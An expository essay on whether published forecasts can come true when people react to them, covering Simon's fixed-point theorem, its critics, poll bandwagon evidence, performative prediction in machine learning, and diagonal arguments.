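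Later economists found that forecasting a market can be harder than the 1954 model suggests. In 1964, Kurt Rothschild extended the model to a crop that farmers grow year after year. By Palacio-Vera's account, if the published forecast is always perfect and the market is stable, the price swings up and down by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles. If the forecasts are imperfect, the price never settles. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan studied a whole economy whose members trade under uncertainty, and required the forecast to be statistically correct. Such a forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This doesn't contradict the 1954 theorem, but it means that one of the theorem's conditions can fail in an economy that looks ordinary.

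### Buck's mistake

Before 1954, the usual argument against public prediction was that it led to a regress. Whenever the forecaster corrects a published figure to allow for people's reaction, people react to the new figure and make it wrong too. This argument had helped to convince Morgenstern.

In "Reflexive Predictions" (1963), the philosopher Roger Buck argued that correct public prediction is possible despite the regress if the corrected forecasts converge on some value. The forecaster would then eventually reach a forecast that remains correct after the public reacts to it. Buck thought Grunberg and Modigliani had proved this. They replied in "Reflexive Prediction" (1965) that he had misunderstood the nature of their theorem, though they called the mistake a tempting one.

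Repeatedly correcting a forecast works in the simplest examples, but not always. The table starts from a forecast of 52% and, at each step, replaces the forecast with the result that publishing it would produce. The first two columns use the mild reactions from the election example. The third uses a stronger underdog reaction in an otherwise tied race, R(p) = 0.5 − 1.5(p − 0.5).

| | Mild underdog effect | Mild bandwagon effect | Strong underdog effect |
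|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| First correction | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| Second correction | 51.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| Third correction | 51.25% | 53.75% | 43.25% |
| Fourth correction | 51.375% | 53.875% | 60.125% |
| Correct forecast | 51.33% | 54% | 50% |

In the first two columns the forecaster does catch up. In the third, each correction overshoots by more than the last. The eighth would put Adams above 100%, so the line for R has to level off at 0% and 100%, and from then on the corrections alternate between those two forecasts. But a forecast of 50% would have been correct all along, because it leaves voters no underdog to help.

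The steepness of the line explains the difference. Let s be its slope, the number of points by which the outcome changes when the forecast goes up by one point. For a straight line with fixed point p*,

R(p) − p* = s(p − p*)

Each correction therefore multiplies the distance from the correct forecast by s. If s is 0.5 or −0.5, the distance halves every time. If s is −1.5, the distance grows by half every time, and the forecast alternates between too high and too low. The theorem applies to steep lines as well as shallow ones, because it requires only continuity.

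Buck had found a sufficient condition for a correct forecast to exist. If R is continuous and the corrections converge, their limit is a correct forecast. But a correct forecast can exist even if the corrections never converge, so an endless regress doesn't prove that one is impossible.

Repeated correction is now a practical question for engineers who run machine-learning systems. When a model's predictions change the behaviour of the people it is about, engineers commonly collect new data and retrain the model, and the new model changes behaviour again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem which guarantees that retraining will settle down, provided that the data respond weakly enough to a change in the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. They regard it as a counterpart to the 1954 theorem. It needs a stronger condition because it also guarantees that engineers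 will reach a stable model by retraining.

A pollster who knows R can work through the halving procedure from the proof on paper and publish only the final figure. One who doesn't know R can learn about it only by publishing forecasts and seeing what happens. Perdomo notes that the 1954 articles did not consider how to find a correct forecast efficiently.

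## Objections to the fixed-point proof, and how a correct forecast can be found

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a published forecast can still come true if people's reaction to it is continuous. Critics replied that real reactions are often discontinuous, and some doubted that a theorem could prove anything about society. Even if the critics are wrong, the proof mainly helps a forecaster who knows R, the way people react to the forecast, and hardly anyone does. Computer scientists have recently shown how to learn, without knowing R, forecasts that remain correct on average after publication, though such forecasts can be less useful than they sound.

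### Votes come in whole numbers

In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, illustrates the objection with a town of ten voters, where a candidate for mayor can get 20% or 30% of the vote but not 25%, so her share cannot vary continuously with the forecast. Barrow made the same objection in a 1998 letter. Simon replied to Aubert in 1982 and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

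Aubert was right that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to whole numbers of votes, but this matters little because a similar proof does. Suppose there are n voters, Adams gets v(k) votes if the pollster predicts k, and raising the prediction by one vote never changes his total by more than J votes. Then some forecast is wrong by at most (J + 1)/2 votes.

1. Let g(k) = v(k) − k, the number of votes by which the result exceeds the forecast. Nobody gets fewer than 0 votes or more than n, so g(0) is at least 0 and g(n) is at most 0.

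2. If g(0) is 0, a forecast of no votes is correct. Otherwise g starts above 0 and ends at 0 or below, so there are two neighbouring forecasts, k and k + 1, with g(k) above 0 and g(k + 1) at 0 or below.

3. Between these two forecasts, the prediction rises by one vote and the result falls by at most J. So g falls by at most J + 1.

4. The errors of the two forecasts therefore add up to at most J + 1, and the smaller error is at most half of that.

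In the example of the mild underdog effect, each extra vote predicted for Adams reduces Adams's actual total by half a vote. After rounding to whole votes, J is 1, so some forecast is within one vote of the result, which is a negligible error in a national election.

An exactly correct forecast may still not exist. Suppose that in the town of ten, Adams gets five votes if the pollster predicts four or fewer, and four votes if the pollster predicts five or more. Every forecast is then wrong by at least one vote.

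The proof uses J only to limit how far the result can fall when the forecast rises. If voters only move towards the candidate forecast to lead, predicting one more vote for Adams never lowers Adams's actual vote. Then g falls by at most one vote each time the forecast rises by one, so it cannot skip 0, and some forecast is exactly right however strongly voters react. Jumps in R can therefore rule out a correct forecast only if they are downward. The same is true when the forecast can be any fraction, and the best forecast is then wrong by at most about half the size of a downward jump. In the earlier example of voters who went against the forecast, Adams's share dropped from 52% to 48% when the forecast reached 50%, so the best forecast was wrong by two points.

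Audun Øfsti and Dag Østerberg, who also criticised Simon in 1982, pointed out that voters see rounded figures. Harel explains that a pollster may calculate 42.8752%, but the public will read or remember 43%. Rounding can remove the correct forecast. With the mild underdog effect, no whole percentage matches the result it produces. Publishing 51% gives Adams 51.5%, which newspapers would round to 52%, and publishing 52% gives her 51%. But the 51% forecast is only half a point out, less than the sampling error of an ordinary poll.

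Harel concludes that without continuity, we have to examine each case to find out whether a correct forecast exists. That is true if the forecast must be exactly right, but if a small error is acceptable, we only need to know how far the result can drop between one forecast and the next.

### Close elections and round prices

A forecast that is wrong by only a few votes can still name the wrong winner. Suppose there are eleven voters, and Adams gets six votes if the pollster predicts five or fewer, and five votes if the pollster predicts six or more. J is 1, and the forecasts of five and six are each wrong by one vote. But Adams needs six votes to win, so every forecast names the wrong winner.

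If the pollster publishes only "Adams will win" or "Adams will lose", there is no intermediate forecast, and it's possible that either one would turn out false if published. Some of Adams's supporters may stay at home when they hear that she will win, and make an effort to vote when they hear that she will lose. Such an electorate behaves like the contrarian diner, even though every voter would be pleased to see an accurate forecast.

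This matters only when the forecast can change who wins, but close elections are common. According to The Loop's *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?*, over one in four parliamentary elections in EU countries since 2000 were decided by less than 2.5 points.

Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, extended the objection to prices. Shops charge $39.99 rather than $40 because many customers refuse to pay $40, so sales drop abruptly at that price. Harel reports Henshel's view that the theorem might be logically impeccable but apply to nothing. Harel agrees that R cannot be continuous when the forecast is a price.

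This doesn't follow, because a jump in *sales* need not produce a jump in *price*. Suppose customers buy 100 units at any price just below $40 and 80 units at $40. If suppliers bring between 80 and 100 units to market, the price will settle at about $40. As supply grows, the price stays level and then falls. So a forecast that changes supply gradually will also change the price gradually.

A jump in the outcome that could rule out a correct forecast has to come from how people react to the forecast. If all growers abandon a crop as soon as its forecast price falls below their costs, a low forecast leads to scarcity and a high price, and a slightly higher forecast leads to a full harvest and a low price. Such a jump is less likely if growers have different costs.

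### What a theorem can show about society

Aubert also objected that Simon was trying to establish a fact about society by mathematics alone, even if only a fact about what is possible. He thought the proof was redundant too, because we already know from experience that published election forecasts can come true.

The theorem shows that if voters react continuously to forecasts, some forecast will come true, but someone still has to find out how voters actually react. This conditional result was enough for Simon, because the regress argument he was answering was meant to rule out every correct public forecast. A single consistent description of an electorate that reacts to forecasts and still makes one of them true refutes that argument.

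Experience is a weaker substitute for the proof than Aubert suggested. If a published poll matches the result, the voters may have ignored it, in which case the match is no evidence about forecasts that people react to. The proof also covers electorates that react strongly, such as the one in which a forecast of defeat made a winning candidate lose.

Øfsti and Østerberg argued that the real burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological" rather than mathematical. They are right that the proof depends on an assumption about people. It assumes that voters respond continuously to a forecast, which Brouwer's theorem requires but doesn't prove. They also objected that the whole debate treats people's knowledge of social forecasts as a strange disturbance, when it is an ordinary part of social life.

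Even given the theorem, philosophers who set social science apart from physics are partly right. An astronomer needs to know only where a comet is going, but a pollster whose forecasts influence voters also needs to know R. This makes correct forecasts harder to work out, though still possible.

### Forecasts that give away what the forecaster knows

Jordan found that using more data can make a correct public forecast impossible. This can happen, for example, because people learn from the forecast what the forecaster knows.

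Suppose fishermen land a large catch of excellent fish in good seasons and a small catch of poor fish in bad ones. Buyers have to order before they see the fish, and only the forecaster knows which kind of season it is. Buyers who can't tell the seasons apart pay $7 in a good season, when fish are plentiful, and $9 in a bad one. Buyers who can tell want more of the excellent fish and less of the poor fish, so the price is $8 in both.

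If the forecaster publishes the same price every season, buyers learn nothing from it, and the prices turn out to be $7 and $9. If the forecaster publishes different prices for good and bad seasons, buyers can infer the season from the forecast, and the price turns out to be $8 in both. Neither policy gives a correct forecast in both seasons. Buyers can infer the season as well from forecasts one cent apart as from forecasts two dollars apart, so their reaction is not continuous.

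A forecaster who never looks at the catch avoids this problem. Buyers learn nothing from a forecast that is always $8, and $8 is correct on average if the two kinds of season are equally common.

### Forecasters who do not know the reaction

Palacio-Vera's model partly avoids the need to know R. After each mistake, the people in it move their expectation some fraction α of the way towards what happened. Suppose all drivers are "hermits", who go against the crowd. If they expect a share Z of traffic on the main road, the actual share is 1.2 − Z, so expectation and outcome agree at 60%.

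Suppose that a forecaster announces 60%, but drivers don't believe it and expect 80%, so only 40% take the main road. If α is 1, drivers then expect 40%, and 80% take it. The traffic swings between the two figures forever. If α is 0.75, their expectations go from 80% to 50%, then 65%, then 57.5%, and eventually settle at 60%. The forecast then comes true, even though nobody believed it at first and the forecaster did not know how far drivers would believe it.

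It comes true only in the long run, though. That may be good enough for traffic, but not for an election, which happens once.

Palacio-Vera is less hopeful about "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. In one of his examples, trackers give a public forecast only half the weight it needs to come true, so a forecast of 7/8 leads to an outcome of 7/16. He concludes that no public forecast can be correct if trackers only partly believe it. But if the outcome in his example is always half the forecast, a forecast of zero would be correct.

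Harel describes a more extreme kind of ignorance. A physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. The prediction prompts an engineer to invent something that does. Harel argues that nobody could have foreseen the invention, so R is undefinable in such cases and a correct public forecast is never possible.

But a reaction that nobody can foresee may still be definite. If the engineer would succeed after hearing the forecast, R has a value for that forecast, even though the physicist doesn't know it. A correct forecast may therefore exist that nobody can find except by luck. Harel also accepts that creativity can spoil private forecasts, so the difficulty isn't limited to public ones.

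People who want a forecast to fail are a different problem. Grunberg and Modigliani compared predicting them to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first, but thought such people unimportant in practice. Harel suggests they dismissed the possibility too quickly. If a government economist sets the price of wheat and predicts the harvest, growers might grow less than predicted, accepting a loss this year to make the official price look too low. Harel thinks this could explain some of the shortages that follow price controls such as Hungary's limits on food prices. This is speculative, since shortages have other explanations and firms that caused them deliberately would try to hide it.

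### How far polls move votes

Election polls are the best-studied case of a public forecast, but researchers still don't know how much polls change votes. *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* reports that votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average when participants saw polls. The extra votes came from moderately popular options as well as the least popular ones, and the effect was similar under different electoral systems.

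Other researchers are more doubtful about bandwagon effects. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Unkelbach, John and Vogel, 2022) describes the findings as mixed, and a 2024 article in The Conversation suggests that anyone looking for evidence of the effect may be disappointed. In *The Power of Polls?*, Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) randomly varied whether participants in simulated election campaigns had access to polls, because the effect of polls on voting was still uncertain.

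Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between electorates. In studies of 1,424 people in total, Lammers and colleagues found that a lack of political expertise strengthened the bandwagon effect.

In French two-round elections, candidates who narrowly came first in the first round were 5.8 percentage points more likely to win the election than those who narrowly came second, according to research by Vincent Pons and Clemence Tricaud reported in UCLA Anderson Review. These voters were reacting to a result rather than a forecast, but the finding supports the critics' claim that people can react abruptly to who is ahead. However, the jump is upwards, because coming first helps a candidate, and an upward jump doesn't rule out a correct forecast.

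Barnfield found that the direction of the polls also affects expectations. In six survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Britain, participants expected a party to do better if its support had grown than if it had the same support without evidence of growth, even when the change was well within the margin of error. Barnfield didn't measure votes, but if votes follow expectations, the reaction to a forecast of 40% will depend on the previous forecast, and the pollster will need a new R after every poll.

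Most of these experiments compare people who see one poll with people who see a different poll or none. This gives only a few points on the curve of R, far fewer than a pollster needs.

### Retraining until the forecast settles

A company whose model makes thousands of forecasts a day can see how people react to them and then adjust the model. Perdomo, Hardt and two colleagues studied this process in 2020. In the theory, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it, a model is a rule with adjustable numbers that turns facts about a person into a forecast. Each time engineers retrain the model, they choose the numbers that would have given the smallest average error on the data collected while the current version was in use. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. Such a model is a fixed point like the one in the proof, except that it is a whole model instead of a single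 forecast.

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- ε measures how strongly people react. If the model's numbers change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε on average.

- γ measures how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from the best one for the current data.

- β measures how much a change in the data can alter the adjustment that reduces the error.

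Let ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is less than 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most ρ. After ten rounds, less than a thousandth of the original distance is left if ρ is 0.5, but as much as 60% may be left if ρ is 0.95.

The pollster's repeated corrections are a special case. When the forecast is a single average and error is measured by the squared difference, β equals γ, so ρ is the steepness of R. That is why the corrections settled down when the slope was 0.5 or −0.5 and swung more and more widely when it was −1.5.

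The theorem assumes that the reaction to a forecast has no jumps, but many institutions act on a forecast only when it crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example from public schools in Wisconsin. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A student's actual chance then drops abruptly when the prediction rises past the cutoff, so there may be no correct forecast.

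### Forecasts chosen at random

Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can deal with such jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random. Even if no single forecast would come true, a suitable mixture of forecasts can be right on average. The forecaster can learn the mixture by making forecasts and observing what happens, without knowing R or assuming that it is continuous.

Perdomo measures success by a collection of tests. Let p be the announced forecast and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A test c gives a weight to each forecast, and may also take into account facts about the person concerned. The forecaster passes if the average of

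c × (y − p)

is close to 0. A test that gives every forecast the same weight checks only whether forecasts and outcomes agree overall, which was the standard in 1954. Other tests can check whether forecasts are right for older patients, say, or whether forecasts near 70% are right.

The forecaster needs a method for choosing each new forecast. One that Perdomo uses is the K29 algorithm, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each possible forecast p, it adds up the errors of all past forecasts, weighted by how relevant they are to p:

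S(p) = sum of w(p, pᵢ) × (yᵢ − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a past forecast, yᵢ is its outcome, and w is a weight that changes continuously with p. If S(p) is positive, the relevant past forecasts were too low on balance. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. If S(1) is 0 or more, announce 1. If S(0) is 0 or less, announce 0.

2. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Find a p for which S(p) = 0 by repeatedly halving the range, and announce that.

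The algorithm uses the same halving procedure as the proof of Simon's theorem, but applies it to S instead of R. The forecaster constructs S from past errors and can make it continuous, so people's reactions don't have to be continuous.

The forecaster chooses p so that the new error never has the same sign as the weighted total of past errors. For a single test with weights no larger than 1, the total error after T forecasts is at most √T, so the average error is at most 1/√T, or 0.01 after 10,000 forecasts.

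The forecaster can turn this record into a lasting predictor by storing the rule used in each round and picking one at random for every new forecast. People react to the forecast they hear, as they did during training, so the stored rules keep producing the same reactions on average. Sampling adds some error, which also shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

The method suits a hospital or a school better than a national pollster because it needs many forecasts, and an election every four years would provide far too little data. Perdomo also assumes that each outcome depends only on the forecast made about that case and on facts the forecast cannot change.

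The result also depends on which tests the forecaster has to pass. If the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the K29 algorithm can pass with useless forecasts, by announcing 0 whenever its past forecasts have been too high on average and 1 otherwise.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Even very demanding tests do not guarantee useful forecasts. Perdomo shows this with an event whose probability depends on the forecast as follows:

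R(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5

R(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5

Every forecast is wrong by one percentage point, so R has no fixed point. But suppose the forecaster announces 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The event happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and 49.1% of the time after the second. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 50.05%.

A strict calibration test would still detect the errors, because it checks the 50% forecasts separately, and the event happened after 51% of them. Perdomo therefore limits the tests to those that change continuously with the forecast. Such a test gives almost the same weight to 50% and 50.1%, so the two errors nearly cancel. By moving the second forecast closer to 50%, the forecaster can make the remaining error as small as desired for any given test.

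These forecasts tell people almost nothing, since the event is about as likely as a coin landing heads. A common measure of accuracy is the squared error, the average of (y − p)². If the forecaster announces p, it comes to

R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p²

| Forecast | How often the event happens | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 50.1% | 49.1% | about 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

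The calibrated mixture has about the largest squared error possible in this example, 25 times that of always announcing 0% or 100%. The extreme forecasts have smaller errors because they make the event almost certain to happen or not to happen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting existing data.

Retraining would not find the better forecasts, because even the best one scores among the worst on data collected under the current forecast. Suppose the forecaster has been announcing 50%, and the event has therefore happened 51% of the time. On those data, the best forecast, 0%, would have a squared error of 0.51, about twice that of the current forecast. Its error would fall to 0.01 only after the forecaster announced it and people reacted.

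A small squared error doesn't make steering desirable. If the event is a heart attack, announcing 0% and announcing 100% are equally accurate, but a heart attack almost never follows the first announcement and almost always follows the second. The forecaster has to decide which outcome is better on grounds other than calibration or accuracy.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that perfect calibration does not guarantee a small error. Simon's critics asked whether a correct public forecast exists, but they did not raise this further problem. In Perdomo's example, a public forecast can be correct on average and still be hardly worth publishing.

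### Finding stable models in 2026

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difficulty of finding a stable model changes sharply at ρ = 1, where ρ measures how strongly people react to the model. Below that value, simple retraining works. Just above it, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in a game that no player has reason to leave. Both problems have solutions, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in a reasonable time.

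This difficulty doesn't affect a pollster who knows R and publishes a single number, because repeatedly halving the range finds the correct forecast quickly. But when a model has many adjustable numbers, Brouwer's theorem may guarantee that a correct forecast exists even though nobody can feasibly calculate it.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by using a mixture of models. They consider *no-regret* learning methods, whose average error over time is no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight. They prove that if the forecaster runs such a method and then picks at random among all the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people react. Unlike Perdomo's 2025 theorem, their result covers forecasts that change facts about people as well as outcomes.

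The main idea of the proof is that checking whether the mixture is stable is almost the same as measuring regret. To measure regret, we test whether some fixed model would have done better on the data that the successive models produced.

In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher, so no forecast comes true. A forecaster who starts at 1 and remembers only the latest outcome, repeating it as the next forecast, announces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. One who starts at 1 and then announces the average of all past outcomes gives 1, 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. About half the outcomes are then 1, so the forecasts are right on average. But each outcome is still about 1/2 away from its forecast, which is the same weakness as in Perdomo's calibrated mixture.

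Learning such a mixture can take a large number of trial models. This is a problem because a social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but introduce a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, describe a method that needs far fewer models. For an error of 0.01, the earlier approach can require on the order of 10,000 models. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the new method needs roughly the number of adjustable quantities multiplied by the natural logarithm of 100, which is about 46 models for ten quantities. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better when the required error is very small.

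If ρ is at most 1, the forecaster doesn't need to keep choosing at random. Farina and Perdomo show that averaging the numbers in their mixture gives a single stable model. This works even when ρ is exactly 1, where nobody had known whether a forecaster with limited data could find one efficiently.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies similar ideas to forecasts that give a range, such as one meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. A range that was wide enough before publication may be too narrow once people react to it, so the paper requires the range to be valid for the data that appear after the model has settled. Its experiments showed a sharp change in behaviour when the measure of people's sensitivity to the model reached 1.

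## Why the impossibility arguments and the fixed-point theorem are compatible

Barrow believed that Popper's and MacKay's arguments ruled out what Simon claimed to have proved, so in *Impossibility* he looked for a mistake in Simon's mathematics. He objected that Simon had applied Brouwer's theorem, which is about continuous quantities, to people's choices. The economist Steven Durlauf reviewed the book in *Times Higher Education* ("Taking it to the limits", 1998) and thought Barrow had missed Simon's point, which was only that a poll can be both public and accurate without logical inconsistency. Durlauf held that this result does not depend on the assumption Barrow had attacked.

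Barrow's letter in reply, *In short* (1998), appeared three weeks later. He repeated his objection and said he had wanted to clear up an apparent discrepancy between Simon's "theorem" (the quotation marks are Barrow's) and "the general theorems of Popper and Mackay forbidding predictions of this self-embodied sort".

Durlauf was right about consistency, because a single example is enough to establish it. A town might have ten voters, of whom five always vote for Adams, four always vote against her, and one votes for her only if the pollster predicts that she will get at least six votes. A forecast of six would then come true, and so would a forecast of five. Both can be checked by counting whole votes, without Brouwer's theorem. Barrow's objection does bear on Simon's more general result, that *every* continuous reaction leaves some forecast correct. For whole votes, a limit on how far the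 result can drop between neighbouring forecasts gives almost the same guarantee.

But Barrow had no discrepancy to resolve. MacKay accepted that a scientist could adjust a forecast so that it came true. In the chapter that Novotný translated, Barrow says that the diner *may* falsify an announced forecast but does not have to. He then imagines a Superbeing that predicts its own actions. The Superbeing cannot be omniscient if it insists on doing the opposite of what it predicts, but it can be if it has no such wish. So on Barrow's account, whether a correct forecast is possible depends on how its recipient responds.

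Durlauf went too far in the other direction when he wrote that the philosophers' claims add nothing to what social science says about self-consistent beliefs. He pointed to the economics of rational expectations, which asks whether beliefs can lead to behaviour that makes those beliefs correct. MacKay adds that a forecast can be self-consistent even though the people who hear it would make no mistake by rejecting it.

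### Four questions for one machine

Ismael imagines an oracle that answers questions by displaying words in an output channel, and asks it about the answer it is about to display. One of her questions has no correct answer, and another has no incorrect one. If the oracle can display only "yes" or "no", there are four possible response functions, which map the displayed answer to the correct one. Her two questions give two of these functions, and two ordinary questions of fact, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", give the others.

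| Question | Correct answer if it displays "yes" | Correct answer if it displays "no" | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sun a star? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the moon a star? | no | no | no |
| Is the answer about to appear "yes"? | yes | no | yes and no |
| Is the answer about to appear "no"? | no | yes | none |

These patterns match the four diners, who were set on soup, set on salad, agreeable and contrarian. Here a single machine meets all four patterns, with the same knowledge and computing power each time. It fails on the contrarian question but can still answer the other three correctly.

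A single contrarian question is enough to prove that no oracle can answer every question. But an oracle can still sometimes be right, even about something its own answer influences. Proving this also takes only one question with a fixed point, such as "Is the answer about to appear 'yes'?".

Popper, Scriven and Wolpert each argued that no predictor could handle every case of some kind. Takács likewise concludes that an omniscient predictor cannot exist "even in a Platonic sense". A pollster can publish one correct figure without being omniscient. Simon argued against the view that reactions to a forecast would always make it false.

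How common are contrarian responses among all conceivable ones? With m possible announcements, each announcement could lead to any of m outcomes, and m − 1 of those would make it false. The share of response functions with no fixed point is therefore

((m − 1)/m)ᵐ

The share of possible reaction patterns that leave no correct public forecast is 1/4 for two possible announcements and 8/27, or about 30%, for three. For a forecast in whole percentages from 0 to 100, it is about 37%, and it hardly changes as more announcements are allowed. So if people's reactions were picked at random, a correct public forecast would exist more often than not. Real reactions are not random, and the actual frequency depends on the people concerned.

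### One theorem behind the diagonal arguments

In 1969 F. William Lawvere used category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structures, to prove a theorem that covers the best-known diagonal arguments, including Gödel's. Lawvere (2006), in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, explains that he wanted to demystify Gödel's result by deriving it from some very simple algebra. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates the theorem for ordinary sets and functions and also uses it to derive Turing's result about whether programs stop.

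Applied to prediction, the theorem works like this. Suppose somebody makes a numbered list of methods for predicting what people will order. For each method there is a diner with the same number, who orders the opposite of what that method predicts for her. Let f(s, t) be the dish that method t predicts for diner s, and let α be the rule that swaps soup and salad. Diner s then orders

g(s) = α(f(s, s))

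With three methods, the predictions might be as follows.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | What she orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner 1 | soup | salad | salad | salad |
| Diner 2 | soup | salad | soup | soup |
| Diner 3 | salad | salad | soup | salad |

No method on such a list can be right about every diner, however long the list is:

1. Suppose that method t is right about all of them. Then g(s) = f(s, t) for every diner s.

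2. This includes diner t, so g(t) = f(t, t).

3. But diner t does the opposite of what method t predicts for her, so g(t) = α(f(t, t)).

4. Therefore f(t, t) = α(f(t, t)), which means that α leaves some dish unchanged. It swaps the only two dishes, so this is impossible.

The proof shows only that each method makes at least one mistake. In the table, each method is wrong about one of the three diners, but the other two methods predict that diner's order correctly, so no diner is unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson granted Scriven the same limited conclusion, that every predictor has some chooser it cannot predict.

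Lawvere stated his theorem the other way round, as a fixed-point theorem. If, for every rule α, the list contains a method that matches the g built from α, then every α has a fixed point. He called the diagonal argument "just the contrapositive" of this. Yanofsky uses the fixed-point form to derive Kleene's recursion theorem and von Neumann's self-reproducing machines. The same algebra therefore shows both that a program can obtain its own text and that no program can correctly answer every question about programs.

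A diagonal argument needs a rule α that has no fixed point. Yanofsky points out that any set with two or more members has such a rule, unless we allow only functions that respect some further structure. Requiring continuity is one such restriction. If the forecast is a share of the vote and voters react to it continuously, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. Such an electorate can't make every possible forecast wrong, so the diagonal argument doesn't apply.

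Barrow was therefore right that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to one diner choosing between two dishes. That is where diagonal arguments work. But it doesn't follow that they also work for the vote share of a large electorate, which can change by very small steps. (Lawvere's theorem does not explain *why* continuous rules have fixed points, and Yanofsky leaves open which fixed-point theorems come from self-reference.)

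### Four different tasks

Scriven had already noticed that he, Popper and MacKay were describing different limits: Popper's on computers, MacKay's on belief, and his own on inference. Simon gave his forecaster a different task from the ones these three considered.

| | What is predicted | Who learns of it | Time allowed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | the whole future state of a closed system that includes the predictor | the predictor itself | the predictor must finish before the event | a forecast as precise as anyone demands |
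| MacKay | one choice, or the complete state of the chooser's brain | the chooser | unlimited calculation | a forecast the chooser would be right to believe and wrong to reject |
| Scriven | which option a contrarian person picks | the chooser, who works it out | enough for predictor and chooser both to finish | a forecast that follows from true information |
| Simon | one number, or a few | everybody concerned | unlimited calculation before publication | a figure that matches the result after publication |

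The same forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another. The forecast of 54% for Adams, which came true because of a mild bandwagon effect, passes Simon's test. It also passes Scriven's, since the pollster inferred it from true information about voters who had no wish to prove anyone wrong. It fails MacKay's, because the voters would not have been mistaken to reject it. It is not an attempt at Popper's task, since it leaves out nearly everything else in the world, including the pollster's own computer.

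The pollster also avoids the regress that troubled Popper. To publish a correct figure, the pollster must know what would follow from each possible announcement, but does not have to predict which figure the calculation will produce, because completing the calculation gives the answer.

Scriven discussed Simon's theorem in his 1965 paper and thought Simon and others had summarised it inaccurately. He gave a different reason why it did not conflict with his own theorem. He argued that the pollster succeeds only because he knows, and the voters don't, how they would vote without a forecast and how they react to one. A rich contrarian voter could find out both by commissioning his own polls, and could then make the forecast false.

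This is true of a voter who wants to spoil the forecast. The contrarian diner only has to order the other dish, but the voter must know how everyone else will vote to falsify a forecast of the total. Even then, his one vote can make an exact forecast wrong by only one. Scriven also mentioned collusion, which could do more damage. If 1,000 voters agree to vote as a block in whatever way makes the forecast most wrong, even the best forecast will be out by 500 votes.

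For everyone else, the success of Simon's forecast does not depend on ignorance. The economist's wheat forecast comes true even if the growers can calculate it themselves. Scriven himself made a related point about voters who know that the pollster has adjusted the figure. Knowing this gives them no reason to ignore the figure, because the adjustment already allows for how many people will do so.

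### Which reactions do people and machines have?

Scriven and Simon disagreed about how voters behave. Scriven thought it "highly plausible" that their reaction sometimes jumps at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. In his example, some of a candidate's supporters desert him as soon as a forecast shows him winning. Scriven concluded that no forecast can be right unless the deserters are fewer than the candidate's majority.

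That is correct when supporters desert a predicted winner, because the result then drops as the forecast passes 50%. But an upward jump doesn't rule out a correct forecast, so Scriven was mistaken to say the same of a bandwagon effect, in which opponents come over to the predicted winner. If Adams would get 52% without a forecast and gains four points when she is forecast to win, the pollster can publish 56% and be right.

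Voters can produce such jumps without being contrarian. Scriven describes people who want a candidate to see that he has some support but don't want him to win. They vote for him only while he looks likely to lose. Others prefer candidate A but will vote for B to stop C if A has no chance. Neither group cares whether the pollster is right; they change their votes because of what they learn from the forecast about how other people will vote.

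Whether the protest voters make a correct forecast impossible depends on how similar the forecasts that make them leave are. Suppose again that 52% would vote for Adams without a forecast, and that four of those points are protest votes. If all the protesters leave her as soon as a forecast puts her above 50%, no forecast comes true. If some wait until her lead looks safer, so that departures are spread evenly between forecasts of 50% and 54%, a forecast of 51% comes true, because a quarter of the protesters leave and her vote falls by one point to 51%.

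No general finding about real electorates settles which of these cases holds. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, a study of a period when districts voted on different days, reports that researchers still dispute whether early leaders usually widen their lead or lose some of it. The answer may depend on the country, on whether voters are reacting to opinion polls or to actual results from elsewhere, and on whether the election is a national runoff or a first-round contest in a district that votes late.

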